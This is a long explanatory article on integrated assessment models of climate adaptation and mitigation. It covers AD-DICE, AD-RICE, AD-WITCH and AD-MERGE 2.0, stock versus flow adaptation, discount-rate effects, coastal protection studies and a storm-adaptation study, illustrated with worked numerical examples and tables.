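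A statement that optimal adaptation in AD-DICE "returns $3.60 for every dollar" would therefore reflect the shape chosen for the cost curve rather than evidence about sea walls or crops. The limits used in fitting allowed a fairly wide range of shapes. If P is 0.3 at the calibration point, protection costs of 7–25% of net damages are consistent with any benefit-cost ratio from about 1.3 to 5.7.

The ratio of 3.6 is also an average over all adaptation spending, including the first units of protection, which cost almost nothing. The last dollar spent prevents exactly one dollar of damage, so the ratio is no reason to spend more on adaptation than the model already does, or to move money into it from emissions cuts.

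### Adaptation pays early and mitigation late

Over the two centuries that de Bruin and colleagues plot, the best P ranges from 0.09 to 0.45 and averages 0.33. By the formula above, the lowest and highest values correspond to about 0.4°C and 3.7°C of warming. Even with mitigation and adaptation both at their best levels, residual damages remain a large part of the total cost of climate change.

De Bruin and colleagues ran the model with one or both policies switched off to measure what each contributes. Using both gives the highest welfare, followed by adaptation alone and then mitigation alone. In their 2007 working paper, mitigation alone raises total utility by 2.21% compared with doing nothing, adaptation alone by 3.15% and the two together by 4.08%. Utility here is the logarithm of consumption, so these percentages are not shares of income, but their relative sizes can still be compared.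 The separate gains add up to 5.36%, more than the two policies achieve together, because the policies are substitutes. Mitigation adds 2.21 percentage points without adaptation, but only 0.93 when adaptation is already in place.

Combining adaptation and mitigation is still better than adaptation alone, so this ranking doesn't mean that adaptation could replace mitigation. The ranking also compares all-or-nothing policies, but a government usually has to decide how to spend the next dollar. Much of adaptation's advantage comes from its earlier benefits. It reduces damage in the decade when society pays for it, whereas emissions cuts bring few benefits for about 60 years because the carbon cycle and the climate respond slowly. A planner who discounts the future gives the earlier benefits more weight.

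The 2009 article gives two dates for when mitigation overtakes adaptation. The first, 2100, appears in the conclusions and is the year after which mitigation prevents more damage than adaptation does. The second, 2140, is based on net benefits, measured as the damage prevented in a decade minus that decade's costs, as a share of output. Adaptation has the larger net benefits until then. Mitigation still costs a great deal in 2100, so it can prevent more damage than adaptation for several decades before its net benefits are also larger. The conclusions of the 2007 version put the net-benefit date at 2130, one model step earlier than its results section does.

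The benefits of mitigation in 2140 come largely from cuts made generations earlier, so none of these years is a date for starting to cut emissions. De Bruin and colleagues warn that policymakers who look only at the near future may spend too much on adaptation and too little on mitigation, because the people who pay for early cuts do not gain from them.

The delay also weakens the effect of mitigation on early adaptation. In the 2007 runs, the best P in the first decades is almost the same with mitigation as without it. Emissions cuts will mainly lower temperatures in the 22nd century, so they barely reduce the flood defences a society needs in 2030.

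### How the discount rate changes the split

De Bruin and colleagues ran AD-DICE with three discount rates on future welfare: the original 3%, which declines over time, and alternatives of 1.5% and 4.5%. A higher rate led to less mitigation and more adaptation, and a lower rate had the opposite effect.

A higher discount rate lowers the present value of emissions cuts because their benefits come decades later. It barely affects the value of adaptation spending in AD-DICE, which pays back within the decade.

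The formula for P contains no discount rate, so discounting changes adaptation only through temperature. A planner with a higher discount rate gives less weight to the future and cuts emissions less. The world then warms more, gross damages rise, and a higher P becomes worthwhile. If a higher rate led to warming of 3°C instead of 2.5°C in some later decade, the best P in that decade would rise from 0.325 to 0.38. The change would be slight in the first decades, when past emissions largely determine the temperature.

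The discount rate matters for the finding that adaptation alone beats mitigation alone. AD-DICE uses logarithmic utility, so its discount rate on money equals its discount rate on welfare plus the growth rate of consumption per head. With growth of 2% a year, the starting rate on money is about 5%, compared with 4% under the rule in Barrage and Nordhaus's working paper, so AD-DICE gives distant damages less weight than a recent DICE does. The article notes that a different discount rate would change the ranking of the policies, but its published runs that vary the rate show the levels of adaptation and mitigation, not the ranking. The OECD likewise concluded that the comparison depends crucially on the discount rate and the level of future damages, and that mitigation becomes more important as the present value of damages rises.

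De Bruin and colleagues later repeated the analysis with the 2007 version of DICE, which has higher damages and assumes that emissions cuts get cheaper over time. The main results held, but mitigation became somewhat more important relative to adaptation. The latest DICE would probably shift the balance further toward mitigation, because its net damages at 3°C of warming are 3.1% of output, compared with 2.4% in the fitted AD-DICE equations.

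### Faster warming and a steeper cost curve

In another set of runs, De Bruin and colleagues halved the effect of trapped heat on air temperature or raised it by half. The coefficient they changed represents the heat capacity of the upper ocean, which in the DICE equations affects how quickly the surface warms but not how much it eventually warms. Although they describe these runs as tests of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, the runs are better understood as tests of slower and faster warming.

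When the climate responds more strongly, the planner chooses more mitigation and more adaptation. After 2190, however, adaptation is higher in the weak-response case, because the planner has cut emissions less and the accumulated warming requires more protection.

The last test replaced the cost curve. In the alternative version, protection costs are

PC/Y = γ1(1/(1 − P))^γ2

with γ1 = 0.000082 and γ2 = 8.19. The parameters of the gross damage curve also change, to 0.00058, 0.0027 and 2.20. This cost curve heads towards infinity as P approaches 1, so perfect protection is impossible at any price. Preventing half of gross damages costs 2.4% of output, against 0.95% on the original curve. The policies keep the same order, with mitigation alone doing slightly better than before.

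De Bruin and colleagues treat this as evidence that their results are robust. It also shows how little we can learn from DICE about the split, because the alternative fits the original DICE damages just as well, with the same p-value of 0.99, but gives different results for adaptation in a hot world. Applying the equal-slopes condition to both versions gives the following figures.

| | 2.5°C, original curve | 2.5°C, alternative | 4°C, original curve | 4°C, alternative |
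|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best P | 0.325 | 0.315 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Protection costs (% of output) | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Residual damages (% of output) | 1.50 | 1.49 | 3.22 | 3.64 |
| Net damages (% of output) | 1.70 | 1.67 | 4.05 | 4.09 |
| Avoided damages per dollar of cost | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

At 2.5°C, near the calibration point, the two versions give almost the same results. At 4°C, their net damages are still within 1% of each other, but the recommended spending on protection is nearly twice as high in one as in the other. Either version can therefore be used to decide how far to cut emissions, but estimating the cost of adaptation requires evidence from outside DICE to choose between them. With the alternative curve, the ratio also rises with warming instead of staying constant at 3.6.

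### Costs and benefits in the same decade

In AD-DICE, the planner chooses P afresh every ten years, and protection bought in one decade has no effect in the next. Optimal adaptation therefore always pays for itself within the same decade, and de Bruin and colleagues conclude that it never takes money away from mitigation. In later terminology, all adaptation in the model is flow adaptation, meaning reactive spending whose costs and benefits fall in the same period.

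The assumption suits some measures well. De Bruin and colleagues give the examples of using sunblock, switching on the air conditioning, and choosing holiday destinations and crop types. *Plan or React?* (Agrawala, Bosello and colleagues, 2011) adds the treatment of climate-related diseases. Switching crops fits less well, because the transition costs come first and the benefits last for many seasons.

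It fails for sea walls, reservoirs, irrigation systems and early warning systems. Suppose a wall costs $100 million and prevents $40 million of damage in each of five decades. If only the first decade is counted, the wall loses $60 million. Over all five decades, the benefits are worth about $106 million at a discount rate of 4% a year, so the wall is just worth building.

A city has to build a sea wall before the wall can protect it, and can't return the wall if the forecast changes. AD-DICE's equations would hold if protection costs could be treated as rent, with the city hiring a sea wall for ten years at a time and paying for each decade's protection in that decade. Carleton and colleagues make a similar assumption about household equipment when they infer the cost of avoiding heat deaths.

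Rent would also change how the discount rate affects P. A higher rate would raise the return that the wall's owner needs on the money tied up in it, making protection more expensive and lowering P. It would still reduce mitigation and increase warming, which would raise P. AD-DICE includes only the second effect, so its finding that a higher discount rate leads to more adaptation may not hold for lasting defences.

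Whether a measure counts as lasting depends partly on the length of the model's time step. An air conditioner with a ten-year life fits inside one AD-DICE period. With the five-year steps that DICE had adopted by its 2016 version, as Cai notes, the same machine would be an investment that provides benefits over two periods.

AD-DICE also assumes that protection costs are a share of output, so a P of 0.325 costs $200 billion in a world economy of $100 trillion and $600 billion in one of $300 trillion. Agrawala and colleagues compare this with AD-WITCH, an adaptation version of another climate-economy model, where a given level of protection has a fixed price in dollars. A fixed price suits a dyke that costs no more as the town behind it becomes more valuable, while a rising price makes sense if wages and building costs grow with the economy. Agrawala and colleagues find both arguments reasonable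 and consider the overall effect debatable, though the difference in cost becomes very large over a century of growth.

### AD-RICE and regional cost curves

A single P for the world can't show where adaptation happens. *International Cooperation on Climate Change Adaptation from an Economic Perspective* (de Bruin, Dellink and Tol, 2009) applied the same method to RICE, the regional version of DICE. The OECD used the resulting model, AD-RICE, in a report the same year. AD-RICE has 13 regions that share one climate, but each has its own output, gross damages, adaptation cost curve and protection level. Each region pays for its own protection, which reduces damages only in that region.

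The best P in each region follows the AD-DICE formula with regional parameter values. De Bruin and colleagues found especially high adaptation costs in India, Africa and the group of low-income countries, and relatively low ones in Japan, China and the United States. In the global formula, doubling the cost of protection at every level would lower the best P at 2.5°C from 0.325 to 0.25. Spending would fall from 0.20% of output to 0.15%, while residual damages would rise from 1.5% to 1.7%. A region where protection is expensive may therefore spend less on it and suffer more, so low spending on adaptation does not imply that a country faces little damage from warming.

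The regional curves are less well supported than the global one. De Bruin and colleagues fitted each curve to the net damages that RICE projects for that region, and the OECD calls the results "rough approximations" of what adaptation could achieve there. Adaptation may look expensive in India partly because RICE projects large damages for the country.

AD-RICE has no cost curve for Russia, eastern Europe and a group of other high-income countries. RICE projects net effects close to zero for these three regions, so AD-RICE assumes that they don't adapt. The last group includes Australia, Canada and Singapore, and its small net effect could combine gains from milder winters in Canada with losses from rising seas in Singapore. Both countries would then have reason to spend money on adapting.

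## Defences built in advance and responses paid for as harm occurs

A city has to pay for a sea wall years before the flood it will hold back. It can wait to pay for pumps, shelters and repairs until a flood comes, when it knows which streets are under water. The wall is stock adaptation, which *Modeling adaptation as a flow and stock decision with mitigation* (Felgenhauer and Webster, 2013) describes as long-lived and capital-intensive. The later spending is flow adaptation. The first version of the AD-DICE model included only flow adaptation, so its planner never had to pay for defences in advance.

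Models with only one kind of adaptation have disagreed about whether mitigation or adaptation should come first. In the flow-only AD-DICE, adaptation prevents more damage than mitigation until 2100. In Francesco Bosello's 2008 model, which treats all adaptation as a stock of protective capital, mitigation does more in the early decades and adaptation comes later. *Climate Policy and the Optimal Balance Between Mitigation, Adaptation and Unavoided Damage* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2010) compares the two and then puts both kinds of adaptation into one model. The earlier models also differed in other ways, including how they treated technical progress, so the kind of adaptation only partly explains the disagreement.

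### How protective capital builds up and wears out

Agrawala and colleagues describe stock adaptation with the same equation that economists use for factories and machines:

SAD(t+1) = (1 − δ) × SAD(t) + IA(t)

SAD is the stock of protective capital, IA is new investment in it, and δ is the depreciation rate, the share of the stock that wears out each period. Flow adaptation needs no such equation because its protection does not carry over to later periods. The adaptation cost for a period is flow spending plus new investment, and does not include defences that earlier generations paid for.

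Suppose a region has dykes worth $1 billion that lose 5% of their value each year. Investing $50 million a year keeps the stock constant, and investing $80 million raises it to $1.03 billion after one year. If the region stops investing, half the protection is gone in about 13.5 years. At a depreciation rate of 10%, that takes less than seven years.

Agrawala and colleagues use a depreciation rate of 5% in their version of AD-DICE and 10% in AD-WITCH, the adaptation version of the World Induced Technical Change Hybrid model. They report that their results held at other rates. A rate of 10% suits an air conditioner better than a well-built dyke, and depreciating sea walls too quickly in a model makes them look like a poor investment.

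### How the discount rate decides between them

An invented example shows how much the choice can depend on the discount rate. One unit of money spent on stock adaptation prevents 0.12 units of damage in the following year. The benefit then shrinks by 5% a year as the defences decay. Its present value is the first year's benefit divided by the sum of the discount rate and the depreciation rate:

Value of one unit of stock = 0.12 / (r + δ)

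At a discount rate of 1.5%, one unit spent on defences prevents damage with a present value of 0.12 / 0.065, or 1.85 units. At 4.5%, the present value is 0.12 / 0.095, or 1.26 units. One unit spent on responses as harm occurs prevents 1.5 units of damage at once, whatever the discount rate. A planner with one unit to spend therefore builds defences at 1.5% and pays for responses at 4.5%. The two options are equally good at 3%.

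| Discount rate | Stock, 5% depreciation | Stock, 10% depreciation | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.85 | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| 3.0% | 1.50 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| 4.5% | 1.26 | 0.83 | 1.50 |

With 10% depreciation, flow spending is the better choice at all three discount rates, and at the two higher ones the defences don't repay their cost. If construction takes five years longer, the value of defences with 5% depreciation falls from 1.85 to 1.71 at the low discount rate and from 1.26 to 1.01 at the high one.

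Spending in the example switches completely from one kind to the other because each unit does as much good as the last. In a real country, the first sea wall protects the most valuable stretch of coast and later ones protect less, so a change in the discount rate would shift the mix gradually.

### One function for both kinds

Amirmoeini, Bahn and colleagues (2026), in *AD-MERGE 2.0*, combine stock and flow adaptation in a model with 15 regions and a detailed energy sector. Their formula for total protection, PT, is

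PT = β1[β2·SAD^ρ + (1 − β2)·FAD^ρ]^(β3/ρ)

SAD is again the stock of protective capital, and FAD is flow spending in the current period. Residual damages, RD, are gross damages, GD, divided by 1 + PT:

RD = GD / (1 + PT)

The protection level P is therefore PT / (1 + PT). A PT of 1 prevents half of gross damages and a PT of 3 prevents three quarters, but no finite PT prevents all of them. The appendix, which contains these equations, treats stock adaptation as proactive and flow adaptation as reactive, but one sentence in the article's main text swaps the labels.

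| Parameter | What it does | Range across the 15 regions |
|---|---|---|
| β1 | Scales the protection that any combination provides | 4 to 4,000 |
| β2 | Sets the weight of stock relative to flow | 0.25 to 0.65 |
| β3 | Sets how fast protection grows when both kinds increase together | 0.30 to 0.93 |
| ρ | Sets how easily one kind can replace the other | 0.40 to 0.60 |

For the United States, β3 is 0.55, so doubling both kinds of adaptation raises PT by only 46%.

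Economists usually express ρ as the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1 / (1 − ρ). If σ is 2, a 1% rise in the price of stock relative to flow makes the planner reduce the ratio of stock to flow by about 2%. If ρ were 1, the two kinds would be perfect substitutes and the planner could buy whichever gave more protection for the money, as in the discount-rate example. With imperfect substitution, one kind can partly replace the other, but does so less well the more the planner relies on it. Agrawala and colleagues give the example of farming, where changing crops and planting dates helps, but irrigation systems make those responses more effective.

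Relying on only stock or only flow adaptation can double the cost of the same protection. For example, if β1 and β3 are 1, β2 and ρ are 0.5, and stock and flow have the same price, one unit of each gives a PT of 1, which prevents half of the damage. Flow alone needs four units to do the same. The elasticity in this example is 2, the same as in Agrawala and colleagues' AD-DICE, and they also find that spending would have to almost double if only one kind were available.

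Their version of AD-WITCH uses an elasticity of 1.2. At that value, flow adaptation alone would cost 64 units in this simple case, 32 times as much as the mixture. The 2010 version used 0.9, and with any elasticity below 1 the formula gives no protection if either kind of adaptation is missing, however much the planner spends on the other.

Agrawala and colleagues had no empirical estimates of these elasticities, so they chose values that seemed reasonable. With any ρ below 1, the function makes the first dollar spent on a neglected kind of adaptation extremely valuable, so the planner always buys some of both. The finding that good policy needs both kinds is therefore largely built into the function. The proportions of the two are more informative, because they also depend on costs, damages and the discount rate.

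### Three kinds of spending in AD-WITCH

Bosello, Carraro and De Cian (2011), in *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, divide adaptation spending in AD-WITCH into three parts. Reactive adaptation is a flow, while anticipatory adaptation is a stock in which new investment takes five years to start providing protection. The third part builds adaptive capacity, the ability to adapt well, and includes better weather services, early warning systems and research into new adaptation technology.

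They call this last part specific adaptive capacity and model it as another stock, which depreciates at 3% a year. It combines with generic capacity, which represents a region's general level of education, knowledge and development, to determine total capacity. The elasticity of substitution between the two is only 0.2, so a forecasting centre is of little use in a country without the institutions to act on its warnings. Total capacity then combines with reactive and anticipatory measures through another function of the same type.

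In AD-WITCH, generic capacity grows in line with productivity, and the planner doesn't pay for it from the adaptation budget. The model's adaptation costs therefore leave out the schools and public services that make adaptation possible. Agrawala and colleagues regard this as an open problem for international finance, since it is unclear how much of a poor country's shortage of public health services and other infrastructure should count as an adaptation cost.

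There is little evidence on the cost of specific capacity. The online appendix to the published version of *Adaptation Can Help Mitigation*, by Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, explains that data existed only for agricultural innovation and early warning systems. They therefore set investment at about 1% of world spending on education and research, or $164 billion in 2060, and describe that share as arbitrarily low.

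In the 2011 results without any mitigation policy, specific capacity accounts for 44% of adaptation spending in 2030 and 16% in 2100. Bosello and colleagues conclude that countries should build capacity first because it makes later measures more effective. This reasoning explains the order, but the 44% share also depends on the arbitrary calibration.

Anticipatory measures start early and receive more money than reactive ones until 2085. By 2100, the world spends $950 billion a year on anticipatory measures, $1,007 billion on reactive ones and $374 billion on capacity. These figures count only new spending, but defences built before 2085 continue to protect people afterwards, so reactive measures probably provide a smaller share of the protection than of the spending.

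### Spending by region

The table below shows the same model's projections of each region's spending over the century, again without mitigation. Amounts are in billions of 2005 dollars, discounted at 3% a year, and the last column shows the total as a share of discounted GDP.

| Region | Reactive | Anticipatory | Specific capacity | Total | Total (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 | 283 | 122 | 563 | 0.06 |
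| Western Europe | 308 | 555 | 353 | 1,216 | 0.15 |
| China | 304 | 63 | 183 | 550 | 0.10 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 278 | 414 | 249 | 941 | 0.58 |
| South Asia | 821 | 803 | 363 | 1,987 | 0.67 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 239 | 236 | 61 | 537 | 0.63 |
| World | 2,600 | 3,051 | 1,774 | 7,424 | 0.19 |

As a share of GDP, South Asia's best policy costs about ten times as much as the United States'. Countries outside the OECD account for 71% of world spending. They need about $200 billion a year by 2050, which Bosello and colleagues put at twice the official development aid of the time, and about $1.6 trillion a year by 2100.

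Richer countries spend a larger share of their adaptation money on anticipatory measures than poorer countries do. Bosello and colleagues give two reasons. Much of the damage in OECD countries falls on coasts and infrastructure, which need lasting defences, while damage elsewhere falls more on farming, health and energy use, which are better suited to reactive measures. Rich countries can also give up some consumption now more easily than poor ones, which often have to wait for an emergency before they act.

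The size of this difference depends on the version of the model. In the 2010 version, which had adaptation research instead of capacity building, anticipatory measures took 88% of OECD spending and 43% of spending elsewhere. In the 2011 version, the shares are 64% and 50% if capacity building is left out. The comparison is rough because the earlier figures are undiscounted and assume that countries cooperate, but the OECD share is higher in both versions, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

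Sub-Saharan Africa spends only 11% of its adaptation budget on specific capacity, the lowest share of any region, although Bosello and colleagues call capacity building especially important in developing countries. The calibration may explain the low share, because they distributed the world total according to the share of GDP each region spends on education, which gives less to regions with small education budgets.

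### Mitigation first, large adaptation spending later

Bosello and colleagues then require the world to stabilise greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, which Agrawala and colleagues associate with warming of about 2.5°C.

| Yearly spending (billions of 2005 dollars) | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation, no mitigation policy | 8 | 250 | 2,331 |
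| Adaptation, with the target | 6 | 136 | 1,021 |
| Mitigation, with the target | 1,149 | 1,590 | 2,133 |

Mitigation costs almost 200 times as much as adaptation in 2030 and about twice as much by 2100. The published version, *Adaptation can help mitigation* (Bosello, Carraro and De Cian, 2013), summarises the pattern as early investment in mitigation followed by large adaptation expenditure a few decades later. Its abstract also calls the two "strategic complements", meaning that using both costs less than mitigation alone.

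Mitigation starts early because power stations last for decades and the climate responds slowly to emissions cuts. Adaptation in AD-WITCH takes at most five years to work, so the planner can wait until damages are larger. The target explains some of the early mitigation, because the planner has to meet it whatever the cost. But mitigation also comes before most adaptation in the 2010 version, where the planner weighs mitigation costs against benefits. The planner in that version cuts emissions by 15–19% throughout the century, while adaptation spending rises from only $2 billion in 2035 to nearly $3 trillion in 2100.

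This doesn't contradict the finding in AD-DICE that adaptation pays early and mitigation late, which concerned the timing of benefits rather than of spending.

The very low adaptation spending before 2030 is much less certain than the order. Bosello and colleagues reran the model without mitigation, doubling damages and lowering the discount rate on future welfare from 3% to 0.1%. Adaptation spending in 2030 rose about 26-fold, from $8 billion to $217 billion, while spending in 2100 rose only 2.4-fold. Doubling damages alone raised the 2030 figure to $97 billion.

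### What two models agree on

*Plan or React?* was the first comparison of adaptation costs across models of this type. Agrawala and colleagues added stock adaptation to AD-DICE, updated it to the 2007 version of DICE and ran it alongside AD-WITCH. Both models use similar damage data, but AD-WITCH has 12 regions and a more detailed energy sector.

| Without mitigation | AD-DICE | AD-WITCH |
|---|---|---|
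| Gross damages in 2100 (% of GDP) | 5 | 4 |
| Net damages in 2100 (% of GDP) | 3 | 2.5 |
| Adaptation spending in 2100 (% of GDP) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Share of stock in adaptation spending, 2035 | almost 80% | about 45% |
| Share of specific capacity, 2035 | not in the model | almost 45% |
| Share of stock, 2100 | about 60% | about 45% |
| Share of specific capacity, 2100 | not in the model | about 15% |

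The share of adaptation spending that goes to stock in 2035 differs greatly between AD-DICE and AD-WITCH, but much of the difference comes from classification. An early warning system, for example, counts as stock adaptation in AD-DICE and as capacity in AD-WITCH. If capacity is counted as stock, lasting investments make up about 80% of spending in AD-DICE and 90% in AD-WITCH in 2035, and about 60% in both by 2100. Amirmoeini and colleagues find a similar trend in AD-MERGE 2.0, where proactive spending is higher at first and reactive spending later catches up.

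AD-DICE's planner starts adapting immediately, while AD-WITCH's planner does very little before about 2025. This is mainly because AD-WITCH sets a fixed dollar price for protection, which is high relative to the smaller economy of the early century. Mitigation costs also rise steadily in AD-DICE instead of starting high, because its planner can cut emissions without first rebuilding the energy system. AD-DICE's results therefore support building lasting defences before relying on reactive ones more strongly than they support spending heavily on mitigation now and on adaptation later.

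In both models, a lower discount rate favours lasting investments. When Agrawala and colleagues cut the discount rate on welfare from 3% to 0.1% in AD-DICE, stock rose by almost 20% to about 82% of adaptation costs. Bosello and colleagues ran the same test on AD-WITCH and found that anticipatory spending in 2100 rose by 37% and capacity spending by 49%, but reactive spending by only 6%. Spending shifts in the same direction as in the invented example but more gradually, as expected when the types of adaptation are imperfect substitutes.

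Stock adaptation, like mitigation, costs money now and brings benefits later. Agrawala and colleagues find that a strong mitigation policy reduces stock adaptation proportionately more than flow adaptation, especially in AD-DICE. The evidence from AD-WITCH is weaker. In the 2011 results, the 550 target cuts anticipatory spending by 55%, about the same as reactive spending (53%), and capacity spending by only 46%.

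### Who pays for each kind

Households and firms can buy most flow adaptation themselves. A family that runs its air conditioner on a hot day pays the electricity bill and gets the cooler rooms. But a sea wall protects everyone behind it, including people who refused to contribute, so few residents have a good reason to pay for it on their own. Economists call goods like this public goods, and governments usually have to provide them.

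Amirmoeini and colleagues describe flow adaptation as decentralised action that needs little investment, and stock adaptation as a public good for the region. Agrawala and colleagues similarly conclude that state budgets pay for infrastructure, while private actors take most reactive measures. But governments often pay for disaster relief, which is a flow, and a farmer who installs irrigation is building a private stock.

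In these models, as in the first AD-DICE, a well-informed planner decides what a country builds. None of them includes the bargaining between taxpayers, ministries and households that decides this in practice. Amirmoeini and colleagues describe the result as a theoretical benchmark, not a forecast. A real government may put off building a dyke because it would have to pay this year for a benefit that may come decades later, leaving households to cope with the flooding alone.

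The two-lever example gives a rough idea of the cost of relying on flow alone. If protection costs 5P² with the best mixture of stock and flow, and relying on flow alone doubles this to 10P², the best protection level falls from 0.375 to 0.15 and the best m rises from 0.375 to 0.51. The total bill rises from 3.75% of GDP to 4.02%. Adaptation spending falls from 0.70% of GDP to 0.21%, so looking only at the adaptation budget would suggest a saving.

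## The evidence behind adaptation costs

Doubling the cost of adaptation cut the best protection level by more than half in the two-lever example. In a real IAM, the optimal split between mitigation and adaptation also depends on what the model's builders assume about that cost. The evidence is best for coasts, where engineers can price a kilometre of sea wall and maps show what lies behind it. Modellers have much less evidence for most other kinds of damage.

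### Protect, retreat or do nothing

*Estimating Global Damages from Sea Level Rise* (Diaz, 2015) presents the Coastal Impact and Adaptation Model (CIAM), which divides the world's coastline into 12,148 segments with a median length of 18 km. Each segment has its own planner, who can build a sea wall, move people and property inland, or do nothing. Every 40 years, the planner adds up the costs of each option, including lost land, lost wetlands and expected storm damage, and picks the cheapest at a discount rate of 4%. The planner knows exactly how far the sea will rise during those 40 years.

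The main part of a wall's cost rises with the square of its height. The planner also pays for the land under the wall and accepts the loss of wetlands, which can't move inland past it. The costs of retreat include moving people and equipment, demolishing buildings and giving up land. Diaz values the lost land at the price of farmland further inland, since the next row of plots becomes the new seafront.

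Planning ahead makes retreat much cheaper. If owners know the sea will reach their buildings, they can let them wear out over 30 years and lose nothing of value when the water arrives. Owners who wait lose the full value of their buildings, and Diaz assumes that moving costs them five times as much.

Choosing the cheapest option everywhere reduces the cost of sea-level rise through 2200 to less than $1.5 trillion in present value, about a tenth of the cost without adaptation. Residual damages are at most that tenth, so P is at least 0.9, compared with 0.325 in AD-DICE at 2.5°C of warming. Part of this difference comes from Diaz's no-adaptation baseline, in which coastal residents ignore the rising sea until it reaches their homes, much like the "dumb farmer" in early crop studies. Diaz also assumes that walls never break (though storms can overtop them) and that everyone in a segment follows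 the plan. The estimate leaves out the cost of catching up on coasts that are already poorly protected.

### How much coast is worth protecting

Diaz finds that retreat is the cheapest choice on most of the world's coastline, while walls are worth their cost where there are many people and valuable property. In a 2018 study, Daniel Lincke and Jochen Hinkel compared protection with no protection on over 12,000 coastal segments, across 125 combinations of sea-level rise, economic development and weight on future generations. Sea-level rise ranged from 30 to 190 cm by 2100. The results in Global Climate Forum's *Large scale coastal protection is cost-efficient* show how unevenly people and property are spread along the coast.

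| Protection is worth its cost in | Share of coastline | Share of floodplain population | Share of floodplain assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 125 combinations | 13% | 90% | 96% |
| Some combinations | 22% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| No combination | 65% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The two studies are compatible, because most of the coastline is nearly empty and most coastal residents live on a small part of it. For the same reason, the price of walls has little effect on the choice between protection and retreat. Suppose a wall costs $10 million per kilometre and would prevent $500 million of damage per kilometre in a city but only $1 million in a village. Even if the price doubled or halved, the wall would be worth building only in the city.

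The total cost of adapting is less certain. Lincke and Hinkel (2021) find that allowing retreat as well as protection lowers the cost of sea-level rise this century by a factor of two to four. *Global investment costs for coastal defense through the 21st century* puts the cost of defences at up to $18.3 trillion, even though these would protect much less than half of the world's coast. This figure isn't directly comparable with Diaz's $1.5 trillion, which is a present value and relies heavily on retreat. Using other discount rates, land values and protection costs changed Diaz's global total by at most a factor of two. The total changed far more when every coastal segment had to be protected, or when no segment could adapt.

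### Lost hours and missing prices

Amirmoeini and colleagues had reliable regional data on only six kinds of climate impact when they calibrated AD-MERGE 2.0: river flooding, coastal flooding, energy demand, labour productivity, health and tourism. They could use CIAM simulations for coasts, estimates of lost working hours for labour, and data on deaths and illness for health. The labour and health figures measure harm, but a modeller also needs to know the cost of preventing some of it.

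Damage studies generally don't estimate the cost or effectiveness of adaptation, so the model's calibration of adaptation relies on more limited evidence and on assumptions. The model leaves out agriculture, extreme weather and ecosystems. When researchers can't list what people do to protect themselves, they can sometimes infer it from behaviour, as Carleton and colleagues did for heat deaths.

### Inferring storm protection from disaster aid

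*Seawalls and Stilts* (Fried 2022) applies this idea to severe storms in the United States. Nobody has a full count of the country's storm protection, which ranges from city drainage systems to wind-proof garage doors. Fried built a model in which households and firms can invest in such protection, and used differences between regions to estimate how well the protection works.

In the 2021 working paper, Fried divides US counties into a low-risk and a high-risk group, each with about half the population. Storms hit 0.2% of households a year in the low-risk group and 2.2% in the high-risk group, so high-risk households have much more reason to protect themselves. Storms in the high-risk group are also 1.98 times as severe, based on wind speeds for cyclones and comparisons of disaster aid for other storms. Without any protection, each affected household there should need roughly twice as much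 aid, but after an adjustment for local income, aid per affected household is only 16% higher. Fried attributes the gap between expected and actual aid to adaptation and sets the effectiveness of adaptation in the model to match.

On this basis, adaptation capital is just over 1% of all US capital, or about $800 billion, according to ASU's *Adaptation could reduce damage from climate-driven storms by a third* (2021). As storms get worse, further investment reduces the added damage by about a third. After subtracting the cost of the investment, the saving is only 11%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that adaptation returns about $1.50 for every dollar spent, compared with $3.60 in AD-DICE. The comparison is rough because the 11% in the working paper measures welfare, which also depends on who bears the losses.

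Fried's method has the advantage of using what Americans have done, but it counts anything that lowers aid in high-risk counties as adaptation. It also uses aid as a stand-in for damage, because reliable county-level damage data don't exist. Fried checked this using large storms, for which damage estimates do exist. More destructive storms received more aid, and the share of damage that aid covered didn't change systematically with storm size.

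The study also raises a problem for standard damage functions, which spread losses evenly over everyone in a region. A homeowner facing a small chance of losing the house has more reason to buy protection than one who is certain to lose the average amount every year. When Fried replaced the storm risk with its average, homeowners' protection relative to their housing capital fell by about 80%. Government policy also affects the observed behaviour. Disaster aid on its own reduces adaptation capital by 5%, because people expect help after a storm, but federal subsidies for protection more than offset this.

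### Old numbers in newer models

IAMs can't easily use a study of one hazard in one country, so many still depend on a small set of older estimates, such as the 1994–2000 studies behind AD-DICE. According to Amirmoeini and colleagues, AD-RICE and the first AD-MERGE both took their adaptation calibration from de Bruin and colleagues' 2009 work. Some IAMs have since updated their damage estimates but largely kept their old adaptation parameters, except for sea-level rise. Because these models share sources, agreement between them is weak evidence that their adaptation costs are right.

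Amirmoeini and colleagues consider most existing assessments of adaptation costs and effectiveness outdated, and cite a 2023 paper by van Maanen and co-authors for the view that current models and scenarios represent adaptation inadequately. In their own update, under current policies and 2.4°C of warming, adaptation lowers the cost of climate change in 2100 from about 6% of GDP to less than 2%, including the cost of adapting. P must therefore be above two-thirds, about twice its value in AD-DICE at similar warming. The update still assumes a well-informed planner, so even these figures may be too optimistic.

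### The dispute over AD-MERGE 2.0

The journal that published AD-MERGE 2.0 in September 2026 also published the referees' comments. In the first round, an anonymous referee pointed out that Amirmoeini and colleagues had not reported the parameters that govern adaptation. The referee also thought the draft weakened its claim to have recalibrated adaptation from data by describing the adaptation cost curve as "conceptual" in a caption.

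Amirmoeini and colleagues then added a table of parameters. It shows that β1, which scales the protection a region gets from its spending, is 4 in Mexico, 2,000 in Western Europe and 4,000 in Japan and South Korea. In the second round of review, published as *Referee #2's comments*, the referee called this range quite wide and noted that Western Europe's high value made the model rely substantially on calibration in a region where actual spending data exist.

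The range is less extreme than it looks, because β3, which sets how fast protection grows with spending, also differs between regions. Suppose a region has protective capital worth 0.1% of its output and spends another 0.1% on flow adaptation, and both enter the formula as shares of output. P would be 0.33 in Mexico, 0.87 in Japan and South Korea, and 0.98 in Western Europe. Almost complete protection at such a low price would be worth checking against real budgets.

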